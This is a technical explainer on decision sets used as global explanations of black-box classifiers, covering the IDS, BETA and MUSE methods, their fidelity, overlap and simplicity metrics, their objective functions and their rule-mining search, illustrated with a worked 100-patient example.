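# Decision sets as global explanations of classifiers: balancing fidelity, unambiguity, simplicity and customization

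## What a decision-set explanation is

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, such as "if a patient smokes and does not exercise, then label the patient depressed". It can be used as a classifier itself, or to explain a more complicated classifier by describing its behavior in a form people can read. When a decision set is used as an explanation, its rules have to match the other classifier's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

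A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. For a patient, the features might be age, sex and symptoms, and the labels "depressed" and "healthy". A learning algorithm builds the classifier from past cases. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a classifier a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and its output gives them no clue. Some classifiers are black boxes because they are secret. For example, the company that owns the COMPAS score, which rates the risk that a person will reoffend, does not publish how it works. Others involve too many calculations for anyone to follow by hand. A single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on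 interpretable machine learning. Decision-set explanations work the same way in both cases, because they use only the black box's inputs and output labels.

People want explanations partly because a classifier can do well for a bad reason. Guidotti and colleagues describe one that distinguished wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background.

### Fitting a readable model to the black box's labels

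A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a particular patient got the label "depressed". A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over all its inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines both as low-complexity models that approximate the black box well over some region. For a global explanation, the region is all of the input space that matters for the task. For a local one, it is a ball of a chosen radius around a single case.

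The usual way to explain a classifier globally is to train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first and is simple enough to read. The user runs a set of cases through the black box and trains the surrogate on the predicted labels instead of the true ones. This is a small change from ordinary training. In *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, the user explains a neural network by training an ordinary decision tree on the network's predicted labels.

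After this swap, the surrogate is scored on fidelity instead of accuracy. Fidelity is computed the same way, as Guidotti and colleagues note, but it compares the surrogate's labels with the black box's instead of with the truth. If the black box wrongly labels a healthy patient depressed, a faithful surrogate should repeat the mistake, since the mistake is part of the behavior being explained. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most surrogates are required to agree with the black box only on a finite set of cases, so their agreement on other cases needs to be checked.

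The same survey traces the idea back to TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's 1995 method for extracting decision trees from neural networks. The idea is still in use. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti (2026) evolves concise rule sets that imitate neural networks, and can do so without the networks' training data.

Decision sets were used for prediction before they were used to explain other classifiers. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) introduced IDS, a method for learning decision sets directly from data. IDS involved no black box, and its rules predicted true labels, such as which of six diseases a patient had. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) then introduced BETA, a framework whose rules imitate another classifier and can be organized around features the user names. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations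 of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presented the framework again under the name MUSE. It kept the same objective function and reported experiments on bail and school records as well as depression diagnoses. Both later papers also compare their framework with IDS, which they adapt to explanation by training it on the black box's labels instead of the true ones.

### One hundred patients

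To illustrate the definitions, suppose a black box has labeled 100 patients as depressed or healthy. The table groups them by three features.

| Smokes | Exercises | Aged 50 or over | Patients | Labeled depressed by the black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | 15 | 15 |
| yes | no | no | 15 | 12 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 | 8 |
| yes | yes | no | 10 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 10 | 6 |
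| no | no | no | 10 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 15 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 15 | 0 |

The black box labels 44 patients depressed and 56 healthy. Most rows contain both labels because the black box also uses features that the table leaves out, so no rules based only on smoking, exercise and age can match it on every patient. The best rules give each row its more common label, which matches the black box on 88 of the 100 patients. The table doesn't show who is actually depressed because fidelity measures only agreement with the black box.

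### Rules, defaults and ties

The smallest piece of a decision set is a predicate, one condition on one feature, which IDS writes as an attribute, an operator and a value: age ≥ 50. A rule is a pair (*s*, *c*), where *s* joins one or more predicates with "and", and *c* is a class label. A decision set is a set of such pairs. Here is one for the 100 patients:

- Rule A: if smokes = yes and exercises = no, then depressed.
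- Rule B: if exercises = yes, then healthy.
- Rule C: if smokes = yes and age ≥ 50, then depressed.

When a patient satisfies exactly one rule, as 55 of the 100 do, that rule supplies the label. The 20 non-smokers who do not exercise satisfy no rule, so the set needs a default label for them. The other 25 patients satisfy two rules, so the set also needs a tie-breaking procedure.

BETA and MUSE set the default to the label that the black box gives most of the uncovered cases. In the example this is "healthy", the label for 13 of the 20 uncovered patients. To break ties between rules, they use the rule that agrees more often with the black box. Rule C covers 25 older smokers. The 15 who do not exercise also satisfy rule A, which gives the same label. The ten who exercise also satisfy rule B, which gives "healthy" where C gives "depressed", so this is a conflicting overlap. Rule B agrees with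 the black box on 40 of the 50 patients it covers (80%) and rule C on 23 of 25 (92%), so these ten patients are labeled "depressed". Overall, the decision set matches the black box on 86 of the 100 patients, a fidelity of 86%.

In its experiments, IDS used the most common label in the training data as the default and settled ties in favor of the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right with how many cases of its class it finds. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that the rarest class might be a better default in fraud detection, where missing a case is costly. *Decision Rules*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes letting the applicable rules vote, perhaps giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define tie-breaking more narrowly than IDS does, using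 it only when the applicable rules disagree.

Across the IDS datasets, the default label or the tie-breaker decided between 14% and 22% of cases. The IDS paper describes this as infrequent, but it means that up to about one label in five does not come from a single rule in the decision set.

### Decision lists and trees

A decision list contains the same kind of rules as a decision set, but joins them with "else". Each case gets its label from the first rule that applies, or from a final "else" if none does. Every case therefore gets exactly one label, so there are no ties to break. However, a later rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers, so readers can't interpret it on its own.

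The IDS paper illustrates this with a list that another method learned from medical records. Its first rule assigns lung cancer to smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness. The second assigns depression to anyone at risk of depression. The third reads: else if BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60, then diabetes. (The BMI values are evidently rescaled.) On its face the third rule concerns weight and age. But a patient reaches it only by failing the first two, so its full condition is:

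not (respiratory illness and smoker and age ≥ 50) and not (risk of depression) and BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60.

Anyone over 60 already meets the age condition in the first bracket. Few people would see from the printed rule that it therefore applies to heavier people over 60 who are not at risk of depression and who either do not smoke or have no respiratory illness.

The effect is starker for the 100 patients if the three rules form a list in the order A, B, C, with "healthy" as the final else. Patients who don't match A or B neither exercise nor smoke. Rule C requires smoking, so it never applies. The ten older smokers who exercise now get "healthy" from rule B, and fidelity falls from 86% to 80%. Moving C to the top restores it to 86%, whereas the order of the rules in a decision set makes no difference.

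Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the difference on medical records of about 150,000 patients. IDS produced 12 rules with an average of 3.17 predicates each, while Bayesian Decision Lists, a method that favors short lists, produced 11 rules with an average of 8.46. Part of this gap arises because they counted the predicates of all earlier rules toward each rule in a list. This is fair for understanding a rule in general, but less so for tracing one patient, who leaves the list at the first match. Guidotti and colleagues consider the average number of conditions evaluated per case a fairer measure for lists. However predicates are counted, the list in Lakkaraju and colleagues' comparison had no rule for two of the six diseases, both rare blood cancers, while the decision set had at least one rule for each.

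A decision tree avoids both the hidden negations and the ties, because each path from the root to a leaf is a rule that states all its conditions, and each case follows exactly one path. Siala and colleagues therefore treat trees as a special case of decision sets in which the default never applies. But a path includes every split along the way, and they cite earlier work showing that many of these conditions can be unnecessary for the prediction.

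The IDS paper notes that decision sets, lists and trees have equal expressive power, so the choice between them is about readability. The advantage of a set is that each rule makes sense alone, but a reader can trust a rule in isolation only where no rule with a different label overlaps it. Rule B, for example, assigns "healthy" to everyone who exercises, yet the full set labels ten of those patients depressed. The way an algorithm learned the rules matters too. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues that most methods that claim to learn unordered rules do not really do so, for instance because they learn the rules for one class after another.

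### Two-level decision sets

BETA and MUSE add one layer of structure. They group the rules under outer conditions, each of which names a part of the population. Formally, a two-level decision set is a set of triples (*q*, *s*, *c*). Here *q* is the subspace descriptor (BETA also calls it a neighborhood descriptor), *s* is the inner condition, and *c* is the label. Both *q* and *s* are conjunctions of predicates, and a case satisfies the rule when it satisfies both. Defaults and ties work as before. For the 100 patients, a short one looks like this:

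If age ≥ 50:
- if smokes = yes, then depressed
- if smokes = no and exercises = yes, then healthy

If age < 50:
- if smokes = yes and exercises = no, then depressed
- if exercises = yes, then healthy

The first line stands for the triple (age ≥ 50, smokes = yes, depressed), and the others follow the same pattern. With "healthy" as the default, these four rules give all 100 patients the same labels as rules A, B and C did, so fidelity is still 86%, but now no patient satisfies two rules. A reader can also easily see how the black box treats older and younger patients differently, because among smokers, exercise affects the label only below age 50.

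Real decision-set explanations are messier. Lakkaraju and colleagues present a BETA explanation of a neural network that diagnoses depression. It has one block for men under 50 and one for women of 50 or over, with two rules in each. One rule labels a man under 50 healthy if he has had depression before but has neither insomnia nor melancholy. Men of 50 or over and women under 50 fall into a third block, headed "Default", whose three rules all assign the label "depression". A woman of 30 who satisfies none of these three rules gets her label from the default function, which the printed rules don't explain.

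The nesting adds no expressive power, but Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that it lets an algorithm choose outer and inner conditions separately, and so reach the same fidelity with a more compact explanation. The nesting also gives users a natural place to put their own questions.

### Four aims that conflict

The BETA paper states four aims: fidelity, unambiguity, interpretability, and interactivity, or customization. Unambiguity means giving each case a single rationale, so as many cases as possible should satisfy some rule and as few as possible should satisfy more than one. Interpretability requires more than a readable format, since nobody can read a decision tree with a hundred levels. In practice it means simplicity, with few rules and few predicates. Interactivity lets users see how the black box behaves for the groups they care about.

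A black box complicated enough to need explaining usually has exceptions that short rules miss, so making an explanation simpler tends to make it less faithful. Making it less ambiguous can reduce both fidelity and simplicity. In the table of patients, the more common label in each row is "depressed" whenever the patient meets at least two of three conditions: smoking, not exercising, and being 50 or over. The three decision sets below capture different amounts of this pattern, each with "healthy" as the default.

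| Decision set | Rules | Predicates | Patients covered | Patients under several rules | Labels that match the black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A alone | 1 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| One "depressed" rule for each pair of risk factors | 3 | 6 | 50 | 15 | 88 |
| Six rules that never overlap | 6 | 16 | 100 | 0 | 88 |

Rule A alone matches the black box on 80 patients but gives no reason for the labels of 70 patients. The three paired rules match it on 88, which is the maximum. However, none of them covers the 50 patients labeled healthy by default, and all three apply to each of the 15 older smokers who do not exercise. In the last set, exactly one rule applies to each patient. This set splits on smoking, then on exercise, and uses age only where age changes the label. Its fidelity is no higher than that of the three paired rules, and it needs twice as many rules and more than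 twice as many predicates.

Which of these explanations is best depends on who will use it. Rule A may be enough for someone who wants a quick impression of the black box, but a doctor who has to justify a "healthy" label to a patient needs rules that cover healthy patients too.

Customization can also make the explanation longer. A doctor might ask how the black box treats patients over 50 compared with younger ones, but rule A does not mention age. An explanation that answers this question has to split on age first, then repeat anything that holds for both groups.

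## Scoring a set of rules: fidelity, ambiguity, coverage and simplicity

An algorithm can only search for a good explanation if it can score one, so fidelity, unambiguity and simplicity must be expressed as numbers. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same eight metrics for BETA and MUSE. Each is a count simple enough to work out by hand for 100 patients.

Four decision sets, labelled A to D, will serve as test cases. The rules earlier called A, B and C are now called the inactive-smoker rule (which predicts depressed), the exercise rule (healthy) and the older-smoker rule (depressed).

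- Set A: the inactive-smoker rule and the exercise rule.
- Set B: the same two rules plus the older-smoker rule.
- Set C: the two-level set from before.
- Set D: the inactive-smoker rule and the older-smoker rule, with no rule for healthy patients.

The default label is "healthy" in all four sets. Sets B, C and D agree on all 100 patients, so they have the same fidelity, 86%. Set A differs from them only on the ten older smokers who exercise, and its fidelity is 80%.

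### The eight metrics

An explanation *R* has *M* rules, where rule *i* is the triple (*qᵢ*, *sᵢ*, *cᵢ*) of descriptor, inner condition and label. The data contain *N* cases, and *b*(*x*) is the black box's label for case *x*. Sets A, B and D have no outer conditions, so we give each a single empty descriptor that every patient satisfies.

The fidelity metric is disagreement:

disagreement(*R*) = Σᵢ |{*x* : *x* satisfies *qᵢ* and *sᵢ*, and *b*(*x*) ≠ *cᵢ*}|

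Disagreement is the number of cases that each rule by itself covers but mislabels, added up across the rules. In set A, the inactive-smoker rule mislabels 3 of its 30 patients and the exercise rule mislabels 10 of its 50, so disagreement is 13.

Unambiguity has two metrics:

ruleoverlap(*R*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ overlap(*i*, *j*), where overlap(*i*, *j*) is the number of cases that satisfy both rules

cover(*R*) = |{*x* : *x* satisfies at least one rule}|

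The double sum counts every pair of rules twice, once in each order. In set B, 15 patients satisfy both rules about smokers and 10 satisfy both the exercise rule and the older-smoker rule, so rule overlap is 2 × 25 = 50. The text of the MUSE paper instead describes the metric as the number of rationales each case gets beyond the first, which would make it 25.

The doubling is harmless, because halving the weight on this metric cancels it. But the two versions differ by more than a factor of two when a case satisfies three or more rules. A case under *k* rules adds *k* − 1 to the count in the text but *k*(*k* − 1) to the formula. In the earlier explanation with one "depressed" rule for each pair of risk factors, 15 patients satisfy all three rules. They have 30 extra rationales in total, but the formula gives 90. The formula also treats harmless and conflicting overlaps alike, so all 25 patients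 in set B count the same.

The other five metrics measure simplicity:

- size(*R*) = *M*, the number of rules.
- maxwidth(*R*) = the largest number of predicates in any single *qᵢ* or *sᵢ*. Inner and outer conditions count separately, so a limit of 7 allows rules with up to 14 predicates in total.
- numpreds(*R*) = Σᵢ (width(*qᵢ*) + width(*sᵢ*)), the total number of predicates, where width is the number of predicates in a condition. A descriptor counts again for every rule under it. Set C has 8 predicates on the page but scores 10.
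- numdsets(*R*) = the number of different descriptors.
- featureoverlap(*R*) = Σ_q Σᵢ (the number of features that appear in both *q* and *sᵢ*), where *q* runs over the different descriptors.

The last metric, feature overlap, is meant to keep the two levels distinct. Set C scores zero because age appears only in its outer conditions. If one inner rule also mentioned age, feature overlap would rise to 2, because the formula compares each inner condition with every descriptor, including those it is not nested under. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review that restates these metrics as measures of complexity, describes feature overlap as a count over nested pairs only, which would give 1.

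The four sets score as follows.

| Metric | Better when | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | low | 13 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| Rule overlap | low | 0 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Cover | high | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Size | low | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum width | low | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of predicates | low | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Number of descriptors | low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
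| Feature overlap | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Fidelity, for comparison* | high | 80% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

### The MUSE objective

MUSE looks for the explanation that maximizes a weighted sum of five terms,

λ₁f₁(*R*) + λ₂f₂(*R*) + λ₃f₃(*R*) + λ₄f₄(*R*) + λ₅f₅(*R*),

subject to three limits: size(*R*) ≤ ε₁, maxwidth(*R*) ≤ ε₂ and numdsets(*R*) ≤ ε₃. The weights λ₁ to λ₅ are zero or more. The user sets the limits, and either the user or a tuning procedure sets the weights.

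| Term | Formula | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | P − numpreds(*R*) | P = 2*WK* |
| f₂ | O − featureoverlap(*R*) | O = *WK* |
| f₃ | O′ − ruleoverlap(*R*) | O′ = *NK*² |
| f₄ | cover(*R*) | none |
| f₅ | F − disagreement(*R*) | F = *NK* |

Here *W* is the largest number of predicates in any candidate condition, and *K* is the number of ways to pair a candidate descriptor with a candidate inner condition. The constants turn penalties into nonnegative rewards, which the search algorithm's guarantee requires. Because the constants are the same for every explanation, they don't affect which one scores highest.

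With all five weights equal to 1 and the constants left out, set A scores 80 − 3 − 13 = 64, set C 63, set B 10 and set D 1. Set A therefore comes first by one point, although it is the least faithful of the four. Set C has 6 fewer disagreements than A but 7 more predicates, so a large enough increase in the weight on disagreements would put C ahead of A.

### Why higher fidelity can lower the score

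In the experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues report a different measure of fidelity from the one in the objective. If *R*(*x*) is the label a case finally gets, after any default or tie-breaking, then

fidelity(*R*) = |{*x* : *R*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)}| / *N*.

The BETA paper calls this the agreement rate. The formula for disagreement in both papers adds up errors rule by rule, which gives 13 for set A and 15 for set B. The MUSE paper's proof relies on this sum, so this is the quantity being optimized. The text of the MUSE paper instead defines disagreement as the number of cases that don't match, which would give 20 for set A and 14 for set B.

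Set B has higher fidelity than set A, 86% against 80%, but worse disagreement. The whole change comes from the ten older smokers who exercise, eight of whom the black box labels depressed. In set A, only the exercise rule covers these ten, and it is wrong about the eight. Set B adds the older-smoker rule, which wins the tie and is wrong about only two. Set B therefore matches the black box on six more patients. Disagreement still counts the exercise rule's eight errors, even though the tie-breaker now overrides them, and adds the new rule's two.

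The default label causes a second discrepancy. Disagreement leaves out the 20 patients whom no rule in set B covers, seven of whom get the wrong label. Subtracting the eight overridden errors from 15 and adding the seven default errors gives 14, the number of patients whom set B mislabels.

Set B can't score higher than A on MUSE's objective under any choice of weights, because it has more predicates, more overlap and more disagreement, with the same cover and feature overlap. Cover doesn't rise because every patient under the older-smoker rule already satisfied another rule. Maximizing the objective can still give 86% through set C, which avoids the overlap by stating the exception but uses five more predicates than B.

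Disagreement measures how far a reader can trust each rule alone, which is a good reason to score rules this way. Someone who reads only the exercise rule will be wrong on 10 of the 50 patients it covers, whatever the tie-breaker does afterwards. Disagreement is also convenient for the search because a new rule adds the same amount to it whatever else is in the set. This makes the metric modular, a simple special case of submodular. How much a rule adds to fidelity depends on the rest of the set. The older-smoker rule adds 21 points to an empty set, whose default label alone matches 56 patients, but only 6 points to set A.

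Disagreement does not count errors made by the default label, so an explanation with no rules has a disagreement of zero. Set D has the lowest disagreement of the four test cases mainly because its rules cover so few patients. Only the cover term in MUSE's objective counteracts this effect.

### How the IDS objective differs

Lakkaraju and colleagues built the earlier IDS objective from seven terms. IDS has no descriptors, but its terms apply to an explanation if the black box's labels replace the true labels. In the table, *S* is the number of candidate conditions and *L* is the length of the longest condition. The last four columns show the count in each term and leave out the constant. For these counts, set C is written as four ordinary rules.

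| Term | Formula | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | *S* − number of rules | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| f₂ | *LS* − total predicates | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| f₃ | *NS*² − overlap between rules with the same label | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| f₄ | *NS*² − overlap between rules with different labels | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| f₅ | number of labels that at least one rule assigns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
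| f₆ | *NS* − mislabeled cases, summed over rules | 13 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| f₇ | cases that at least one rule labels correctly | 67 | 75 | 73 | 35 |

IDS scores the number of rules, whereas MUSE only caps it. IDS also scores repetition (f₃) and contradiction (f₄) between overlapping rules separately, so a user who minds contradictions more can give f₄ a larger weight than f₃.

The sixth term encourages precision and is the same as MUSE's disagreement term. The seventh, f₇, encourages recall and has no equivalent in MUSE. MUSE's cover term counts any patient covered by some rule, even if the rule is wrong, while f₇ counts a patient only when a rule is right. Set B correctly covers eight more patients than set A, so IDS can score B above A if recall has enough weight, whereas MUSE can't.

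The fifth term favors sets that have a rule for every class, which counts against set D. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed this term from the objective and retrained IDS on the medical records, the new set had no rule for myelofibrosis, one of the two rare blood cancers.

They ran the same test on the precision term, f₆, and without it the share of patients under no rule rose from 13% to 19%. They explain that this term makes the algorithm cover the data. But the formula doesn't support that, since adding a rule can lower f₆ or leave it unchanged but never raise it. The term f₇ does reward coverage, yet removing it raised the uncovered share by only one percentage point. The tuning or the randomness of the search may explain these results.

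### What the published overlap figures mean

For its experiments, the IDS paper reports five metrics: the number of rules, their average length, the fraction of classes with a rule, the fraction of cases under no rule, and "fraction overlap". The first four need little explanation, although average length can mislead. Adding the exercise rule to set D makes the explanation longer but lowers the average from 2 predicates to 1.67. The fifth is harder to interpret:

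fraction overlap(*R*) = 2 / (*M*(*M* − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ overlap(*i*, *j*) / *N*

This is the share of all cases that an average pair of rules has in common. (The paper prints the sum with *i* ≤ *j*, which would include each rule's overlap with itself. Its stated range of 0 to 1 is right only without those self-pairs.)

Set B has three pairs of rules, which share 15, 10 and 0 patients. The average is 8.3 patients, so fraction overlap is 0.083, even though a quarter of the patients satisfy two rules. The gap widens as the number of rules grows, because most of the extra pairs may share no patients. If a quarter of all cases satisfied exactly two rules in a set of 12, which has 66 pairs, fraction overlap would be below 0.004.

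The published figure for IDS on the medical records is 0.09, for 12 rules. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so under the formula the average patient satisfies both rules in 0.09 × 66 ≈ 5.9 pairs. A patient who satisfies four rules accounts for six pairs, so a typical patient would have to satisfy about four of the 12 rules, even though 13% satisfy none.

An overlap concentrated in a few patients does not fit the figures either. The default label or the tie-breaker decided at most 22% of cases in any IDS dataset. Since 13% of patients fell under no rule, at most about 9% fell under more than one. To produce an average of 5.9 pairs, each of those patients would have to satisfy practically all 12 rules, which together describe six different diseases.

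The published overlap of 0.12 for CN2, an older rule learner in the same comparison, raises the same doubt. CN2 produced 38 rules with nearly ten predicates each, which make 703 pairs. At that overlap, the average patient would satisfy both rules in about 84 pairs, which would require satisfying 13 or 14 rules.

The numbers make much more sense if 0.09 is the share of patients who satisfy more than one rule. Then 13% under no rule and 9% under several add up to 22%, the top of the range the paper gives. This is an inference, since the paper prints only the formula for pairs. The definition matters because Lakkaraju and colleagues accepted only decision sets with a fraction overlap of at most 0.10 when they tuned IDS. Set B would meet that limit under the formula for pairs but far exceed it if overlap is the share of patients who satisfy more than one rule.

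The BETA and MUSE papers both report a rule overlap of 1% to 2% and a cover of 95% to 98%, for their own method and for IDS. Both metrics are counts, however, and neither paper states what the counts were divided by to get percentages. For cover, it is presumably the number of cases. For overlap, set B's figure could be 25% (the share of patients with two rules) or 50% (the formula's count divided by the number of patients). Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 5% of cases to fall under several rules when tuning MUSE, so the reported overlap is probably a share of cases too.

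Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, avoid the dilution by dividing the overlap of two rules by the cover of one of them. In set B, 60% of the patients under the older-smoker rule also satisfy the inactive-smoker rule, and the other 40% also satisfy the exercise rule, so the older-smoker rule covers nobody new. Neither 0.083 nor 25% shows this. Siala and colleagues take the pairs of rules with different labels and measure the share that overlap at all. Set B scores 50%, about the average they found for the decision sets of a learner called Orange. For another learner, Boomer, nearly every such pair overlapped. The measures from IDS and MUSE count only overlaps that occur in the data, so they can miss a clash between two rules on a kind of patient that the data lack.

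### When the default label does the work

Sets B, C and D have the same fidelity because they assign identical labels. But in set D, 60 patients get their label from the default, and they account for 51 of its 86 matches. Reporting coverage alongside fidelity shows how much a set relies on its default.

Decision sets like D occur in practice. Antony and colleagues tested several rule learners on twelve datasets and found that IDS rules covered only 35% of test cases on average, while rules from RIPPER, an older method, covered 31%. They call this the "high accuracy-low coverage problem", because the default label can keep accuracy high while the rules leave most cases uncovered. By contrast, the IDS paper reported 87% coverage, and the BETA and MUSE papers reported 95% to 98%. The experiments are not directly comparable, since Antony and colleagues used other datasets, trained on true labels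 and took their candidate rules from ensembles of decision trees. Even so, IDS users cannot assume that coverage will be high.

Their remedy is to maximize only coverage and set limits on everything else: a minimum accuracy for each rule, and maximums for the number of predicates per rule, the number of rules, and the overlap between any two rules. Their two algorithms covered more than 2.5 times as many cases as IDS on average. A user can understand these limits directly, but weights are harder to interpret. Filip and Kliegr (2019), who reimplemented IDS in *PyIDS*, point out that the terms of the IDS objective have different scales, so a weight does not correspond to any particular value of a metric.

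Overall fidelity can also hide how well an explanation matches the black box on each label. The black box labels 44 patients depressed and 56 healthy. Set A matches it on only 27 of the depressed patients (61%), but on 53 of the healthy ones (95%). Sets B, C and D match it on 35 of the 44 and 51 of the 56. Calculating fidelity separately for each class, as Moradi and Samwald did in 2021 for unbalanced data, shows these differences. Set A's overall fidelity of 80% is also less impressive given that labeling everyone healthy already gives 56%.

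### Where these metrics stand among others

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed automatic ways to evaluate explanations of all kinds, from rules to heat maps. They gathered metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and assigned the groups to seven aims: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The metrics from IDS, BETA and MUSE fall into five of the groups. (An "explanans" is the explanation that a method produces.)

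| Metric | Group in the review | Aim in the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rules and predicates | Explanans Size | parsimony |
| Rule overlap | Overlap | parsimony |
| Cover | Input Coverage | coverage |
| Classes with a rule (IDS only) | Output Coverage | coverage |
| Fidelity | Output Faithfulness | fidelity |

Dembinsky and colleagues do not treat unambiguity as a separate aim. They put overlap under parsimony and cover under coverage. Putting overlap under parsimony makes sense when two rules repeat each other, but less so when they contradict each other, since a contradiction leaves the reader unsure of the label. They list only five publications that measure overlap, three of which are the IDS, BETA and MUSE papers, compared with 34 for output faithfulness. Their scheme does not include customization. They also leave out a similar property, controllability, on the grounds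 that it concerns presentation and that the only known way to measure it involves users.

Neither the MUSE objective nor its reported metrics test three other properties in the scheme: internal faithfulness, continuity and consistency. Output faithfulness compares only labels, and two models can give the same labels for different reasons. Internal faithfulness, a separate group, covers whether the surrogate and the black box rely on the same features. Continuity is whether similar cases get similar explanations, and consistency is whether a second run produces the same rules.

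Dembinsky and colleagues also warn about judging surrogates by metrics that their training already optimizes. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The low overlap and high cover reported for MUSE are open to this objection, since both are terms in its objective. Reported fidelity is less exposed because it differs from the disagreement that MUSE minimizes, although it is used to tune the weights. Few of the metrics in the review come with a threshold for a good explanation, so a fidelity of 86% or an overlap of 2% is most informative when compared with the score of another explanation of the same black box.

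## Generating candidate rules and searching for the best set

To build a decision set, IDS and MUSE first collect a pool of candidate rules, then search it for the subset with the highest score. Both stages limit the result, because the search can select only rules in the pool, and the pool usually has far too many subsets to try them all.

### From black-box labels to candidate rules

Once the black box has labeled the data, the second step is to cut numeric features into ranges, because the next step, mining, needs conditions that are either true or false. For example, *Diverse Rule Sets* (Zhang and Gionis, 2020) cuts each numeric feature into five ranges. The cut points limit fidelity. If a black box treats smokers aged 46 and over differently from younger ones, but the only cut is at 50, no rule can use age to separate a 47-year-old smoker from a 30-year-old.

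The third step is to find conjunctions of predicates that hold for enough cases to be worth a rule. Lakkaraju and colleagues use Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding conditions that often occur together. The user sets a support threshold, the smallest share of cases for which a conjunction must hold. Apriori counts single predicates first, joins those that meet the threshold into pairs, joins the pairs that meet it into triples, and so on. Adding a predicate to a conjunction can never make it hold for more cases, so when a conjunction falls below the threshold, Apriori can skip every longer conjunction that contains it.

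The three yes/no features of the 100 patients give six predicates. Each predicate holds for 50 patients, so all six pass a threshold of 25 patients. Ten of the 12 pairs also pass. The other two, smokers who exercise and non-smokers who don't, fail with 20 patients each. Four of the eight triples contain a failed pair, so Apriori skips them without counting. It counts the other four and rejects them because each has only 15 patients. This leaves 16 conjunctions. At a threshold of 1%, all 26 would pass.

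The number of possible conjunctions grows quickly with the number of features. Three yes/no features allow 3³ − 1 = 26, since each feature can appear as "yes", as "no" or not at all. Twenty features allow about 3.5 billion.

IDS then pairs every surviving conjunction with every label. With two labels, the 26 conjunctions become 52 candidate rules. Filip and Kliegr contrast this with CBA, an older method that keeps only rules that are right often enough. IDS's approach gives the search more rules to choose from but uses more time and memory. Each MUSE rule has an outer condition as well as an inner one. Unless the user names features of interest, MUSE takes both from the same list, which gives 26 × 26 × 2 = 1,352 candidate triples for the 100 patients.

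Selecting the rules is the last step and the hardest. Even the 52 single-level candidates have about 4.5 quadrillion subsets.

### What a 1% support threshold excludes

Lakkaraju and colleagues set the threshold at 1% for both IDS and MUSE. The MUSE experiments used depression records of about 33,000 people, so a condition had to hold for about 330 of them. Suppose 300 patients take an unusual drug and the black box labels all of them depressed. No candidate condition can mention the drug, because too few patients take it. The explanation could mislabel all 300 and lose less than one percentage point of fidelity, so the fidelity score wouldn't reveal the problem.

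In the medical records used for IDS, a candidate rule must cover at least 1% of patients, or about 1,500 people. If fewer than 750 patients have a rare disease, every candidate rule that predicts it is wrong more often than it is right.

MUSE can describe somewhat smaller groups, because its threshold applies to the outer and inner conditions separately. Two conditions that each hold for 1,000 patients may both hold for only 50, and MUSE can still combine them in one rule. But the outer condition, which defines the group, must still hold for at least 330 patients.

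Lowering the threshold admits rules that cover smaller groups but also enlarges the pool of candidates. *Fast and accurate rule selection for interpretable decision sets* (2023), a US patent, describes a compromise that gives each class its own threshold, so rare classes can have rules that would be too rare in the data as a whole.

Zhang and Gionis object to filtering candidate rules by frequency at all. A frequent conjunction may just combine common conditions that are unrelated to each other or to the label. Counting the frequent conjunctions is also intractable in general, and Zhang and Gionis prove that counting the accurate ones is too.

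### Diminishing returns

The search methods in IDS and MUSE depend on the objective being submodular. Take two sets of rules, *U* and *V*, where *V* contains everything in *U*, and a rule *e* that is in neither. A function *f* is submodular if, for every such choice,

*f*(*U* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*U*) ≥ *f*(*V* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*V*).

In other words, adding a rule to a set helps no more than adding it to any smaller set contained in it. Coverage behaves this way. The older-smoker rule covers 25 patients, so it adds 25 to the coverage of an empty set. It adds only ten to a set containing the inactive-smoker rule, because the two rules share 15 patients. It adds nothing to set A, which also has the exercise rule.

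Adding the older-smoker rule to a larger set also brings a larger overlap penalty. In these three cases, the rule raises MUSE's rule overlap by 0, 30 and 50.

Adding a rule can also lower the total score, so the best set may have fewer rules than the limit allows. Maximizing such an objective is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But if the objective is submodular and never negative, some algorithms are guaranteed to reach at least a fixed fraction of the maximum. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose one such algorithm for IDS and another for MUSE.

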